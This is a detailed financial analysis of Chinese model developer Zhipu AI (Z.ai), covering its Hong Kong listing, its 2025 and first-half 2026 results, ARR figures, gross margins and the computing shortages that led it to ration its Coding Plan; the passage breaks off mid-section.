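# Zhipu AI's 2025 results: revenue up 132% after its Hong Kong listing

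## The company, its listing and the March 2026 announcement

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. Its models are called GLM, short for General Language Model. On 31 March 2026 Zhipu published its 2025 results, the first since its shares began trading in Hong Kong that January. Revenue rose 131.9% to RMB724.3 million, about US$105 million, while the net loss widened to RMB4.72 billion. In China the company competes with start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and with much larger internet groups, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

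### Founders and early models

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where its three founders met. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang Jie earned his doctorate there in 2006 and then worked on AMiner, an academic search platform that has served more than 30 million users. Zhang Peng joined the group after a master's degree in 2005. Liu Debing, who has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. They founded Zhipu in June 2019 and still run it. Tang is chief scientist, Zhang is chief executive and runs the commercial side, and Liu chairs the board and handles investors and capital.

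After OpenAI launched GPT-3 in May 2020, Zhipu put all its effort into large language models and took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project whose model had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models of that size took too long and cost too much to train, so the company switched to smaller ones of its own design. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters and bought used graphics processors from game developers to keep the cost down. The resulting model, GLM-130B, came out in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT.

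GLM-130B, which worked in both Chinese and English, led to a conversational model, ChatGLM, and a small version that could run on a single graphics processor, according to TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025). Later, after some internal debate, management decided to focus more on tools that write software and carry out tasks, and less on chat. Much of what Zhipu's managers told investors in March 2026 was about demand for those tools.

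### Three names for one company

Zhipu goes by three names. "Zhipu" comes from its Chinese name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang, and is still the stock's Chinese name. The company registered the English name "Knowledge Atlas Technology" on 26 March 2025, when it converted into a joint stock company ahead of a share sale. It listed and published its 2025 results under that name.

The company began using "Z.ai" as a brand for users abroad in July 2025. It later adopted the name as its official English name, as announced in *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). Hong Kong's companies registrar certified the change to Z.AI Co., Ltd. on 8 July 2026, and the shares began trading under the short name Z.AI on 17 July. The Chinese name and the stock code, 2513, did not change.

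### What Zhipu makes and how it sells it

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, small units that are often a word or a piece of a word. Suppliers measure usage in tokens and charge per token.

Training builds a model by having computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts text well. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, whereas the cost of inference grows with every customer request. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* therefore records computing for training under research spending and computing for customers as a cost of sales.

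Zhipu releases its main GLM models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the models. (The company calls this "open source", though its own glossary defines that term by reference to source code.) A business with enough computers and skilled staff can therefore use GLM without paying Zhipu. Zhipu earns its money from customers who prefer to have the company install or run the model for them.

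On-premises deployment means that Zhipu installs a model on the customer's own computers, usually as a project adapted to that customer's needs. It suits organisations that want to keep sensitive data inside their own systems, and it brought in nearly three quarters of Zhipu's revenue in 2025.

In cloud deployment, the model runs on computers that Zhipu provides. Customers access it through an application programming interface (API), a standard set of commands that lets one program use another, and pay by usage or by subscription. One subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, launched in 2025 and lets programmers use GLM models inside their coding tools. Zhipu reports the cloud business as "open platform and API".

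Another label, Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), can mislead because sources use it differently. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, counted local installation as MaaS and so attributed all of Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2025 to it. Caixin Global used the term when writing about sales through the API.

### The listing of 8 January 2026

Zhipu first planned to list in Shanghai. In April 2025 it registered with the Beijing securities regulator for the preparatory stage of a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 put Zhipu under pressure, and that its workforce shrank from about 1,000 to about 800 by the middle of the year. The national regulator did not respond to the Shanghai proposal, and by mid-December the company had turned to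 Hong Kong. By then it had raised more than RMB8.36 billion over eight rounds from private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop rival models.

To list in Hong Kong by the ordinary route, a company must show either past profits or revenue above a set floor together with a minimum market value. Zhipu had never made a profit and its 2024 revenue was only RMB312.4 million, so it could not meet any of these tests. It listed instead under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which admits "specialist technology" companies, including AI developers, that do not yet meet those thresholds.

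The company offered 37,419,500 new shares, or 8.5% of its enlarged share capital, at HK$116.20 each. That price valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before an offering opens, took HK$2.98 billion of the stock, close to 70% of the offering. According to CGTN, they included Beijing state capital, insurers and large public funds. Small investors in Hong Kong oversubscribed their part of the offering 1,159 times, and institutions abroad oversubscribed theirs about 15 times.

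Zhipu's shares opened about 3% up on their first day of trading, then slipped to HK$116.10, just below the offer price, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). They closed at HK$131.50, a gain of 13%, which valued the company at about HK$57.9 billion (Wang, 2026, *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*). Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, called the listing the world's first by a large-model developer. That is true only of companies whose main business is building such models, because Alibaba and Baidu, which also build them, had been listed in Hong Kong for years. MiniMax listed a day after Zhipu.

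Reports of how much the listing raised differ because of dates and fees. The sale of 37,419,500 shares raised HK$4.35 billion, the figure in most news coverage. Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Global Offering and HK Listing* (2026) gives the amount as "over HKD 4.3 billion" and notes that this excludes the over-allotment option. The company received about HK$4.17 billion after fees and expenses.

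The larger figure of HK$5.0 billion reflects the over-allotment option. The underwriters had promised buyers 5,612,900 more shares than the company was initially issuing, an extra 15%, and some buyers had agreed to wait for delivery. If the shares trade at or below the offer price, underwriters can buy the missing shares in the market, which also supports the price. If the price rises above that level, they can have the company issue more shares at the offer price.

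Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, disclosed in a notice of 4 February 2026 that the bank responsible for stabilising the share price had bought 722,600 shares on the first day of trading, at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20 each. The bank later sold them for between HK$190.70 and HK$262.00 each. Because the market price was so far above the offer price, the underwriters exercised in full their option to take extra shares on 4 February. Zhipu issued all 5,612,900 of these shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$652 million before costs and HK$633 million after them.

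Total gross proceeds came to HK$5,000,365,000, or about RMB4.52 billion. The company had earmarked 70% of the money from the listing for research and development.

### The results of 31 March 2026

The table gives the headline figures that the company published on 31 March. Its auditor, KPMG, checked them against the audited accounts.

| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312.4 | 724.3 | +131.9% |
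| Gross profit | 175.9 | 296.7 | +68.7% |
| Research and development spending | 2,195.4 | 3,180.4 | +44.9% |
| Net loss | 2,958.0 | 4,718.2 | +59.5% |
| Adjusted loss | 2,465.6 | 3,182.0 | +29.1% |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the product. The adjusted loss, the company's own measure, leaves out pay in shares, the cost of the listing, and changes in the carrying amount of shares that early investors had the right to sell back to the company. Revenue grew by a larger percentage than any other line, but from a very low base. It rose by RMB412 million over the year, while research spending rose by RMB985 million.

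Zhang Peng spoke to reporters the same day, mostly about the months after the period in the table. Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that demand for computing had climbed steeply since February and that Zhipu was speeding up its move to Chinese-made chips to meet it. Zhang said that careful optimisation let GLM models run on those chips about as efficiently as on the best foreign ones. His comparison was about inference, so it doesn't show whether the same chips can train a leading model.

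Zhang also said that Zhipu had raised the price of API calls by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and that call volume had still grown by 400%. He expected "exponential growth" from the cloud business and said Zhipu measures its commercial progress against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The 2025 revenue includes neither this growth nor any sales from GLM-5, the flagship model the company was counting on, which Zhipu released only in February 2026. The company expected to become profitable through higher revenue and better efficiency but gave no date.

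On 1 April the shares rose as much as 35% during the day, their biggest jump since late February. China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b value after AI fever override loss* (2026) reported a US$14 billion increase in market value.

The 2025 accounts are a poor explanation for a rise of that size, because they were worse than the market had expected. Revenue was about 4% below the average analyst forecast of RMB756 million, and the net loss was almost RMB1 billion larger than the forecast RMB3.76 billion. Investors seem to have been buying on the news about 2026. Olivia Xu, an analyst at JP Morgan, pointed to accelerating demand and to the 83% price rise, which she read as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability.

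## What the revenue figures count

Zhipu's RMB724.3 million for 2025 is recognised revenue. Under international accounting rules, a company records revenue when it delivers what the customer bought, which may be well before or after the customer pays. The figure therefore excludes signed orders that Zhipu has yet to deliver and includes the full price of finished installations, even if the customer still owes the money.

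Zhipu's managers also quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which projects a recent rate of sales over a year and does not come from the accounts. The ARR figure for August 2026 implied that sales in that month alone exceeded the cloud revenue Zhipu had booked from January to June.

### Where the 131.9% came from

On-premises work accounted for RMB270.0 million of the RMB411.9 million increase in revenue in 2025, about 66%, and cloud sales accounted for the other RMB141.9 million. Cloud sales grew much faster, by 292.6% compared with 102.3% for on-premises work, but from only RMB48.5 million. On-premises sales still made up most of the year's revenue, at RMB534.0 million (73.7%), compared with RMB190.4 million (26.3%) for cloud.

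Zhipu introduced a second breakdown of its revenue, by product line, in the Knowledge Atlas Technology results for 2025, because it said deployment method no longer covered its range of products. The four lines are the open platform and API, "enterprise-level agents" (systems that use a model to plan and carry out a company's tasks with other software), "enterprise-level general-purpose large models", and technical services.

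Zhipu's new breakdown only divides the old on-premises category into three lines and leaves the cloud category whole. The open platform and API line equals the old cloud figure to the nearest thousand yuan, and the other three lines add up exactly to the old on-premises figure. A split between metered calls and subscriptions would have been more useful for judging how steady the revenue is.

The table combines the 2025 figures with those in Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

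| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud (open platform and API) | 48.5 | 190.4 | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| On-premises, total | 263.9 | 534.0 | 161.8 | 372.2 | 128.7 |
| – general-purpose models | 214.5 | 365.7 | 147.6 | 218.2 | 67.0 |
| – agents | 47.5 | 165.7 | 13.7 | 151.9 | 55.6 |
| – technical services | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
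| Total revenue | 312.4 | 724.3 | 190.9 | 533.5 | 953.9 |

Nearly three quarters of 2025 revenue came in the second half of the year. Cloud sales were more than five times those of the first half, and on-premises sales more than doubled. Agent revenue was the most concentrated in the second half, at RMB151.9 million compared with RMB13.7 million in the first.

Zhipu correctly reported that agent revenue rose 304.4% in the first half of 2026 from the same period in 2025. But that revenue was just over a third of what agents had brought in during the second half of 2025. Project deliveries may cluster late in the year, or demand may have weakened. A single full year of half-yearly figures isn't enough to tell which.

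Zhipu became less dependent on any one customer in 2025. A single customer accounted for RMB59.5 million, or 19% of revenue, in 2024, but no customer reached 10% in 2025.

### When Zhipu books a sale and when it gets paid

Under accounting rules, a company books revenue either all at once ("at a point in time") or in instalments as it performs a service ("over time"). Zhipu booked RMB668.0 million of its 2025 revenue at a point in time, which was 92% of the total, up from 80% in 2024. Revenue booked over time fell from RMB61.9 million to RMB56.4 million, while total revenue more than doubled.

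Zhipu also disclosed that its contracts run for a year or less. Companies with such short contracts are allowed to leave out the value of work that customers have ordered but not yet received. Zhipu does so, which means its accounts include no order backlog for estimating the next year's sales. Most of the 2025 revenue came from completed deliveries, so Zhipu had to make new sales to repeat it.

Unpaid invoices (trade receivables) rose 239% during 2025, from RMB100.2 million to RMB339.2 million, while revenue rose 132%. Customers owed Zhipu the equivalent of 32% of annual sales at the end of 2024 and 47% at the end of 2025. The rush of work late in the year explains much of this increase. Of the RMB303.2 million left after an allowance for bad debts, RMB243.5 million was less than three months old.

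At 31 December 2025, invoices from the previous six months stood at RMB263.3 million after the allowance. The interim accounts show that RMB109.5 million of this, roughly two fifths, was still outstanding at 30 June 2026, when the invoices were between six and twelve months old.

Slow-paying project customers are the most likely cause, because Zhipu asks its cloud customers to pay in advance or within 60 days. Wei Linhua, a technology journalist, says slow payment and high labour costs were among the reasons Zhipu wanted to move away from custom installations (Wei, 2026, *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*).

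Receivables kept rising in 2026 and reached RMB838.1 million at the end of June, most of it recent. Advance payments from customers also grew over those six months, from RMB148.6 million to RMB302.3 million. Zhipu records these payments as a liability and counts them as revenue only as it delivers the service.

### Users in 218 countries, revenue from China

Zhipu said in its 2025 results that its business spanned 218 countries and regions. In a note to the same accounts, it said that its revenue came "substantially" from customers in mainland China and that it was therefore giving no breakdown by country.

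Both statements can be true, because a handful of users is enough to put a country on the list, whereas revenue depends on how much they spend. Open weights widen the gap between use and revenue. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, demand from abroad rose so much that the company could handle only about 10% of the traffic itself, according to Li Jia's *智谱分析师交流会*, an account of a September call with analysts. Most of the rest went to other firms that ran the open model on their own machines.

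"Substantially" is vague enough that foreign sales in 2025 could have been 2% or 15% of the total. The condensed interim accounts have no geographic note. The annual accounts describe Zhipu's main business as providing model services "in the PRC", but the interim accounts omit those three words. Sales abroad have probably become more important.

### The first half of 2026

In the next accounts, the cloud business moved in the direction Zhang Peng had forecast in March. Zhipu's total revenue for the first six months of 2026 was RMB953.9 million, up 399.7% from a year earlier and more than it made in all of 2025. Cloud sales made up 86.5% of the total. On-premises sales fell 20.5% to RMB128.7 million.

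The comparison with a year earlier makes Zhipu's growth look stronger than it was, because the first half of 2025 was so weak. Compared with the second half of 2025, total revenue rose 79%. Cloud sales quintupled, while on-premises sales fell by almost two thirds.

Zhipu attributed the fall in on-premises sales to a stricter choice of projects and industries, and to customers moving to its API. Those moves would shift existing revenue into the cloud category, but they cannot be the main reason for cloud growth, because on-premises sales fell by only RMB33 million from a year earlier while cloud sales rose by RMB796 million.

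It is less clear how far Zhipu planned the change. Z.AI wrote in the interim announcement that it had "proactively scaled back" the licensing of models for installation. But according to Long Yue's *智谱电话会*, board secretary Xiao Lei told analysts on a call about the same results that the company had not designed the new revenue mix, and that it followed naturally from better models. The two explanations don't fit together well, and the decline was probably partly a choice and partly a result of circumstance.

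Despite its growth, Zhipu reported revenue for the first half of 2026 that was 29% below the RMB1.35 billion forecast compiled by Bloomberg, a far larger miss than the 4% of the year before. Wei gives three reasons for the shortfall. Bank of America's analysts thought demand had picked up later than forecasters assumed, since GLM-5.2 only came into wide use in mid-June. Investors had also underestimated the price war among model developers, and they had expected on-premises sales to hold up while the cloud business grew.

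The last of these probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. If on-premises sales had matched those of the first half of 2025, they would have closed 8% of it. Even a repeat of the unusually strong second half would have closed only about 60%. The effect of the price war is hard to assess from revenue alone, because Zhipu was raising its own prices at the time. Timing is the best-supported explanation, and Zhipu's ARR figures for the spring and summer also support it.

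MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025, to US$79 million, so it grew faster than Zhipu from a smaller base. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax recognised US$116.6 million in revenue, compared with US$142 million at Zhipu, as converted in Mo and Baptista's *Zhipu AI first-half revenue grows 400%* (2026). Zhipu's recognised revenue was about a third higher than MiniMax's in 2025 but only about a fifth higher in the first half of 2026. Measured by ARR in August, Zhipu was two and a half times as large as MiniMax.

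### Annual recurring revenue

ARR is a measure used for software sold by subscription. A supplier estimates the coming year's subscription income by multiplying one month's by twelve. The estimate is reasonable if customers have signed up for long periods and rarely leave. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) describes ARR as an estimate from long-term subscription contracts.

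Zhipu's figure rests on looser commitments, since most of its cloud customers pay for the tokens they use and can stop at any time. TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*, an essay on whether ARR suits model developers, points out that such customers often connect to several suppliers at once. They can shift work to a better or cheaper model without waiting for a contract to end.

Subscriptions appear to bring in little of Zhipu's revenue. Companies normally book a subscription fee over the period it covers, and in the first half of 2026 Zhipu booked only RMB99.6 million that way across all its businesses. If it follows this practice, subscriptions brought in at most 12% of its cloud revenue. That share may have risen since, because a shortage of computing power forced Zhipu to restrict sales of the GLM Coding Plan for much of the half-year.

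Jia Lele, in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (2026), argues that investors should discount Zhipu's ARR because the company booked 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a point in time. The argument is sound about contracts, but metered customers won't necessarily leave. A firm whose programmers use GLM all day may stay as long as any subscriber.

Customer concentration is another concern. Zhipu reported that token use on its platform grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while daily usage by its ten largest customers grew 98-fold. If the company measured both the same way, those customers' share of traffic more than doubled, though some of that increase was bound to happen because customers get into the top ten by growing fast. Losing one or two of them could lower ARR quickly.

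#### Checking the March figure

In March 2026 Zhipu put the ARR of its API business at US$250 million (about RMB1.7 billion). This was 60 times the level of a year earlier, according to *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), Dolphin Research's notes on the results call. The ARR is equivalent to sales of about RMB142 million a month. Cloud revenue averaged RMB137.5 million a month in the first half of 2026, so the accounts appear to confirm the March figure.

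The match is partly luck, because the average covers January and February, when sales were lower, and June, when they were much higher. Xiao said on the August call that ARR was US$530–540 million at the end of June, which implies about RMB300 million a month. If monthly sales had risen in a straight line from RMB142 million in March to RMB300 million in June, those four months alone would have totaled about RMB880 million, more than the RMB825.2 million of cloud revenue that Zhipu booked in all six months.

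Sales may have hardly grown in April and May and then jumped in June, which would reconcile the numbers. That agrees with Bank of America's account of GLM-5.2 and with Xiao's description of growth in pulses as computing power became available. ARR may also include money that the accounts don't yet count as revenue. Xiao told analysts that ARR measures income from orders as management sees it, and that the accounts spread some of that income over later periods.

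#### From US$250 million to US$1.6 billion

The table shows the ARR figures that Zhipu's managers gave during 2026 and the monthly sales they imply. Apart from the March figure, the conversions use a rate of RMB6.72 to the dollar.

| Date | ARR | Implied sales per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | US$250 million | RMB142 million |
| End of June | US$530–540 million | about RMB300 million |
| Early July | US$1 billion | about RMB560 million |
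| August | US$1.6 billion | about RMB900 million |
| First half of September | US$1.8 billion | about RMB1,010 million |
| Guidance for the end of 2026 | US$3 billion | about RMB1,680 million |

The US$1 billion ARR figure surprised people who followed the company. One investor quoted in 36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* had expected Zhipu to reach US$1–1.5 billion only by the end of the year. Six weeks later, Zhipu missed its revenue forecast by 29%. The two results differ mainly because the accounts ended on 30 June, while the ARR figure reflected business after that date.

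There were good reasons for sales to rise in August. Zhipu had raised US$4 billion in July and could rent more computers. It fully reopened the Coding Plan around the start of August, and managers reported a 15-fold rise in sales. It also released a new flagship model, GLM-5.3. Still, the way a company calculates ARR can exaggerate a real increase, and this could happen in several ways at Zhipu.

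Zhipu's annualized sales figure depends on the period used. Sales in August were about US$133 million, and multiplying by twelve gives US$1.6 billion. TMTPost notes that the company also multiplied sales from the last week of August by 52, which gave more than US$2 billion. That week must have brought in at least US$38 million, compared with a weekly average of about US$30 million for the month. Neither figure is wrong, but using the shorter period raises the result by at least a quarter.

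The period used to calculate ARR may also explain why it appeared to double between the end of June and early July. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) dates the US$1 billion figure to early July. If the June figure was based on the whole month and the July figure on only the latest week or two, much of the jump would come from the change of method.

MiniMax's ARR of just over US$800 million was one week's revenue multiplied by 52, so the fair comparison is with Zhipu's US$2 billion, which gives the ratio of two and a half. Using Zhipu's US$1.6 billion figure instead would give a ratio of only about two.

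Advance payments could have a stronger effect. If a programmer pays RMB1,200 in August for a year's subscription, the accounts would show RMB100 of revenue for the month. A measure based on orders might count all RMB1,200 in August and then multiply it by twelve, giving an ARR of RMB14,400. A careful company would avoid this by spreading the payment over the year first. It is unclear whether Zhipu does so, because neither of its results announcements defines ARR or gives a figure for it. The question matters most for August, when customers who had waited months for the Coding Plan could buy it.

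Xiao used Anthropic as a guide and put its ARR at two to four times its recognised revenue, depending on the date. Zhipu was within that range in June, when its ARR was 3.6 times its cloud revenue of RMB986 million (about US$147 million) over the previous twelve months. A high ratio is normal for a company growing this fast, since ARR reflects the latest month and annual revenue includes earlier months when revenue was lower.

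#### The year-end guidance

On 31 August Zhipu gave its first forecast for year-end ARR, US$2.4 billion, which Xiao described as a straight-line projection. On 16 September management raised it to US$3 billion. The company had just arranged a further US$5 billion of financing, and managers said that a lack of computing power would no longer hold back sales in the short term. They also expected to start booking a share of cloud providers' revenue in October.

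Part of the increase may come from a broader definition. Jia attributes the US$1.6 billion for August to Zhipu's cloud platform alone, while the US$1.8 billion Li reports for early September covers all of its businesses. At the first-half rate, on-premises work would add only about US$38 million a year. New orders could add more. Managers said that within a month of GLM-5.3's release, customers had placed over RMB1 billion of orders for "Co-work", in which GLM carries out professional tasks inside a company's own systems. That is nearly eight times the on-premises revenue of the whole first half. Lü Qian, in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (2026), cautions that Zhipu has not yet booked these orders as revenue.

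Zhipu's US$3 billion target is for annualized sales in December 2026, not revenue for the whole year. If monthly sales followed the table and then rose evenly to RMB1.68 billion in December, and if Zhipu could book all of them as revenue, it would earn about RMB6.8 billion in the second half. Full-year revenue would then be about RMB7.8 billion (US$1.2 billion), more than ten times the 2025 figure. The actual figure is due in Zhipu's annual accounts by the end of March 2027.

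## Price, cost and margin on each sale

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales. These costs are mostly computing power in the cloud business and, in on-premises work, the effort of installing a model and adapting it to the customer. The remainder has to cover training, research and marketing. Zhipu's gross margin was 56% in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026.

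The table shows the margins for each part of the business. The margins for the second half of 2025 come from subtracting the half-year accounts from the full-year accounts.

| Gross margin (%) | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 3.3 | 18.9 | −0.4 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| On-premises | 66.0 | 48.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 37.9 |
| – general-purpose models | 69.6 | 47.0 | 58.5 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
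| – agents | 49.3 | 52.3 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 35.6 |
| Whole company | 56.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 37.7 | 26.4 |

### Why the margin fell in 2025

Zhipu's overall margin fell by 15.3 percentage points in 2025 even though its cloud margin rose from 3.3% to 18.9%. On-premises work became much less profitable, and more of the company's sales came from the cloud, where the margin was still lower.

Zhipu's overall margin fell mainly because its on-premises margin fell, and less because sales shifted toward cloud. In 2024, on-premises work made up 84.5% of sales and cloud 15.5%. If those shares had stayed the same, the 17.2-point fall in the on-premises margin would have cut the overall margin by 14.5 points and the improved cloud margin would have added 2.4 points, leaving it at about 44.2%. But cloud's share of sales grew by 10.8 points, and its 2025 margin was about 30 points lower than the on-premises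 margin. This shift cut the overall margin by another 3.2 points.

The breakdown depends somewhat on the order of the steps. At 2024 margins, when the two businesses were 63 points apart, the shift towards cloud lowered the overall margin by 6.7 points and the weaker on-premises margin lowered it by 12.7. The on-premises decline has the largest effect in either order.

Knowledge Atlas Technology gave the same two causes but listed the growing share of cloud first and a "temporary decline" in the on-premises margin second. The decline lowered the overall margin roughly two to four and a half times as much as the shift to cloud did. The on-premises margin fell again in the first half of 2026, so the decline has not been temporary so far.

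The problem in 2025 was with general-purpose models installed for businesses, where revenue grew by 70.5% but the direct cost of delivery almost tripled, from RMB65 million to RMB194 million. Zhipu said it had put more resources into delivery because customers' needs were more varied. It attributed the improvement in its cloud business to more efficient inference, economies of scale from a larger computing pool, and higher prices.

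In 2026 the margin on agents fell to 35.6%, while the margin on general-purpose models recovered slightly from its low in the second half of 2025. Zhipu attributed the fall in the on-premises margin mainly to a changed mix of products, but the mix accounts for less than 4 of the 21 percentage points lost since the first half of 2025. The rest came from lower margins within each product line.

Zhipu's overall margin fell 11.3 points between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the shift to cloud sales explains at least 7.5 of them. Cloud sales brought in 12% of the company's gross profit in 2025 and 81% in the first half of 2026, so its margin now depends mostly on what it charges for a token and what that token costs to produce.

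### Price rises in 2026

In March, Zhang Peng announced that API prices had risen 83% since the end of 2025 and that call volume had risen 400%. By 31 August, the average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. If Zhipu calculated both price figures the same way, most of the increase came in the first three months, and prices rose about 10% between March and August.

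New models account for part of the increase. GLM-5 launched in February at US$1.00 per million input tokens and US$3.20 per million output tokens. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* calls this expensive compared with earlier GLM versions, though Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much for input and nearly eight times as much for output. A customer who moved from an older GLM model to GLM-5 would pay more per token even if Zhipu did not change the older model's price.

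Zhipu also raised the price of the GLM Coding Plan for new subscribers by at least 30% on 12 February, effective immediately, as Li and Cash reported for Reuters. It also ended its discount on first purchases. Zhipu raised prices much more on 31 July, when it introduced new plans. The table uses monthly prices from JRJ's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026).

| Coding Plan tier | Earlier in 2026 (RMB) | New plans (RMB) | New price as a multiple of old |
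|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 49 | 118 | 2.4 |
| Pro | 149 | 538 | 3.6 |
| Max | 469 | 1,078 | 2.3 |

*Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) gives the same two prices for the Pro tier and notes that the model behind the plan had improved from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3. The allowances also changed. The new plans provide monthly credits, which Zhipu deducts according to the tokens a subscriber uses, at half the rate outside peak hours.

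Many subscribers paid less than the new list price. Ifeng's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) reports launch discounts of 30% on annual plans and 20% on quarterly ones until 15 August. Most existing subscribers could keep renewing at the old price. The July increase came too late to affect the first-half margin.

### The shortage of computing power

Zhipu raised its prices while it was short of computing power. After it released GLM-4.7, the model before GLM-5, so many programmers signed up for the Coding Plan that at busy times users got slow answers, and errors when they sent several requests at once, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot! KNOWLEDGE ATLAS AI is in urgent need* (2026). On 21 January Zhipu announced that from 23 January it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to a fifth, to protect the service for existing users. It also promised to act against "malicious" use,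 according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*.

GLM-5 made the shortage worse. Traffic exceeded Zhipu's expectations, and in February the company apologised to Coding Plan users for poor transparency, a slow rollout of the new model and a badly designed upgrade process. KrASIA's *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout* reports that subscribers to Max, the most expensive tier, got full access first. Pro subscribers could face limits at peak times, and Lite subscribers had to wait for a gradual rollout. Zhipu offered refunds to affected Pro and Lite subscribers.

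Reports differ on whether Zhipu then stopped selling the plan altogether. Yicai Global wrote in September that the company had "temporarily suspended sales" after GLM-5 nearly exhausted its computing reserves, but gave no dates. *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (Lü, 2026) describes a temporary limit on the number of places. *2026国内AI编程订阅横评*, by the news account Tiantian Shixun Guangjiao (2026), reported on 28 July that Zhipu was still releasing a limited stock at 10:00 each day under the restriction that began on 23 January.

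Zhipu therefore seems more likely to have rationed sales daily for about six months than to have suspended them for the whole period, though it may have stopped sales completely for shorter periods. A programmer who tried to buy after the day's stock had sold out would have noticed little difference. Zhipu lifted the limit on 31 July, after adding capacity.

Rationing also affected existing subscribers. At the end of April, Zhipu stopped automatically renewing its oldest plans, which had no weekly limit. By late July, using GLM-5.2 between 14:00 and 18:00 consumed a subscriber's allowance at three times the basic rate. These changes gave some customers less computing for the same fee, which is effectively a price rise, though it doesn't appear in list prices.

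Complaints continued after the plan reopened. In October Zhipu compensated some subscribers who found the model had become less capable, according to JRJ's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026). Zhipu promised them an extra reset of their usage allowance when its next model came out. The report gives no cause for the drop in quality.

Other Chinese developers were short of computing capacity too. In *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”*, Zhao Lidong, who heads the chip company Enflame, told Cui that supply was tight worldwide but the gap was especially large in China. Moonshot halted new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July because of overwhelming demand, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). A general shortage makes it easier to raise prices, because customers turned away by one supplier can't count on finding capacity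 at another. It is unclear whether Zhipu could keep its prices up once capacity is plentiful.

### Do the price and cost figures fit the margin?

Zhipu reported that its average API price had doubled and that, since the beginning of the year, the cost of producing a token had fallen by 80%. It linked the lower cost to running its models on a large cluster of Chinese-made chips. Together, these two changes should have greatly increased the cloud margin.

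In 2025 Zhipu spent RMB81.10 on direct costs for every RMB100 of cloud sales. If it sold the same tokens at twice the price and a fifth of the cost, it would take in RMB200 and spend RMB16.20, leaving a margin of about 92%. The higher price alone would lift the margin to about 59%, and the lower cost alone to about 84%.

Zhipu's cloud margin was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, which the company described as a gain of about 25 percentage points from a year earlier and about 6 points from 2025 as a whole. Most of the year-on-year gain had come by the second half of 2025, when the margin was 22.4%. The margin rose only 2.2 points over the next six months. Cloud revenue grew by 412% between those two half-years and direct cloud costs grew by 397%, so direct costs per yuan of cloud revenue barely fell.

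#### Dates and averages

The margin covers January to June, but Zhipu published its price and cost figures on 31 August, which could explain much of the mismatch on costs. The cluster of Chinese-made chips ran GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model that Zhipu released in August, so some or most of the 80% saving may have come after June.

Timing is a weaker explanation in the case of prices, because API prices had already risen 83% by the end of March. At that higher price, even with no reduction in cost, the 2025 margin of 18.9% would have been about 56%. An overall margin of 24.6% would therefore mean that Zhipu made only about 15% of its first-half cloud sales at the higher price, but the second quarter probably brought in more than half of those sales.

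#### What customers paid per token

More likely, the average customer did not pay twice as much for each token. Token use had grown more than 40-fold by the end of August, and a 40-fold increase at twice the price would multiply revenue by 80. Cloud revenue averaged about RMB27 million a month in the second half of 2025, and 80 times that is about RMB2.2 billion a month.

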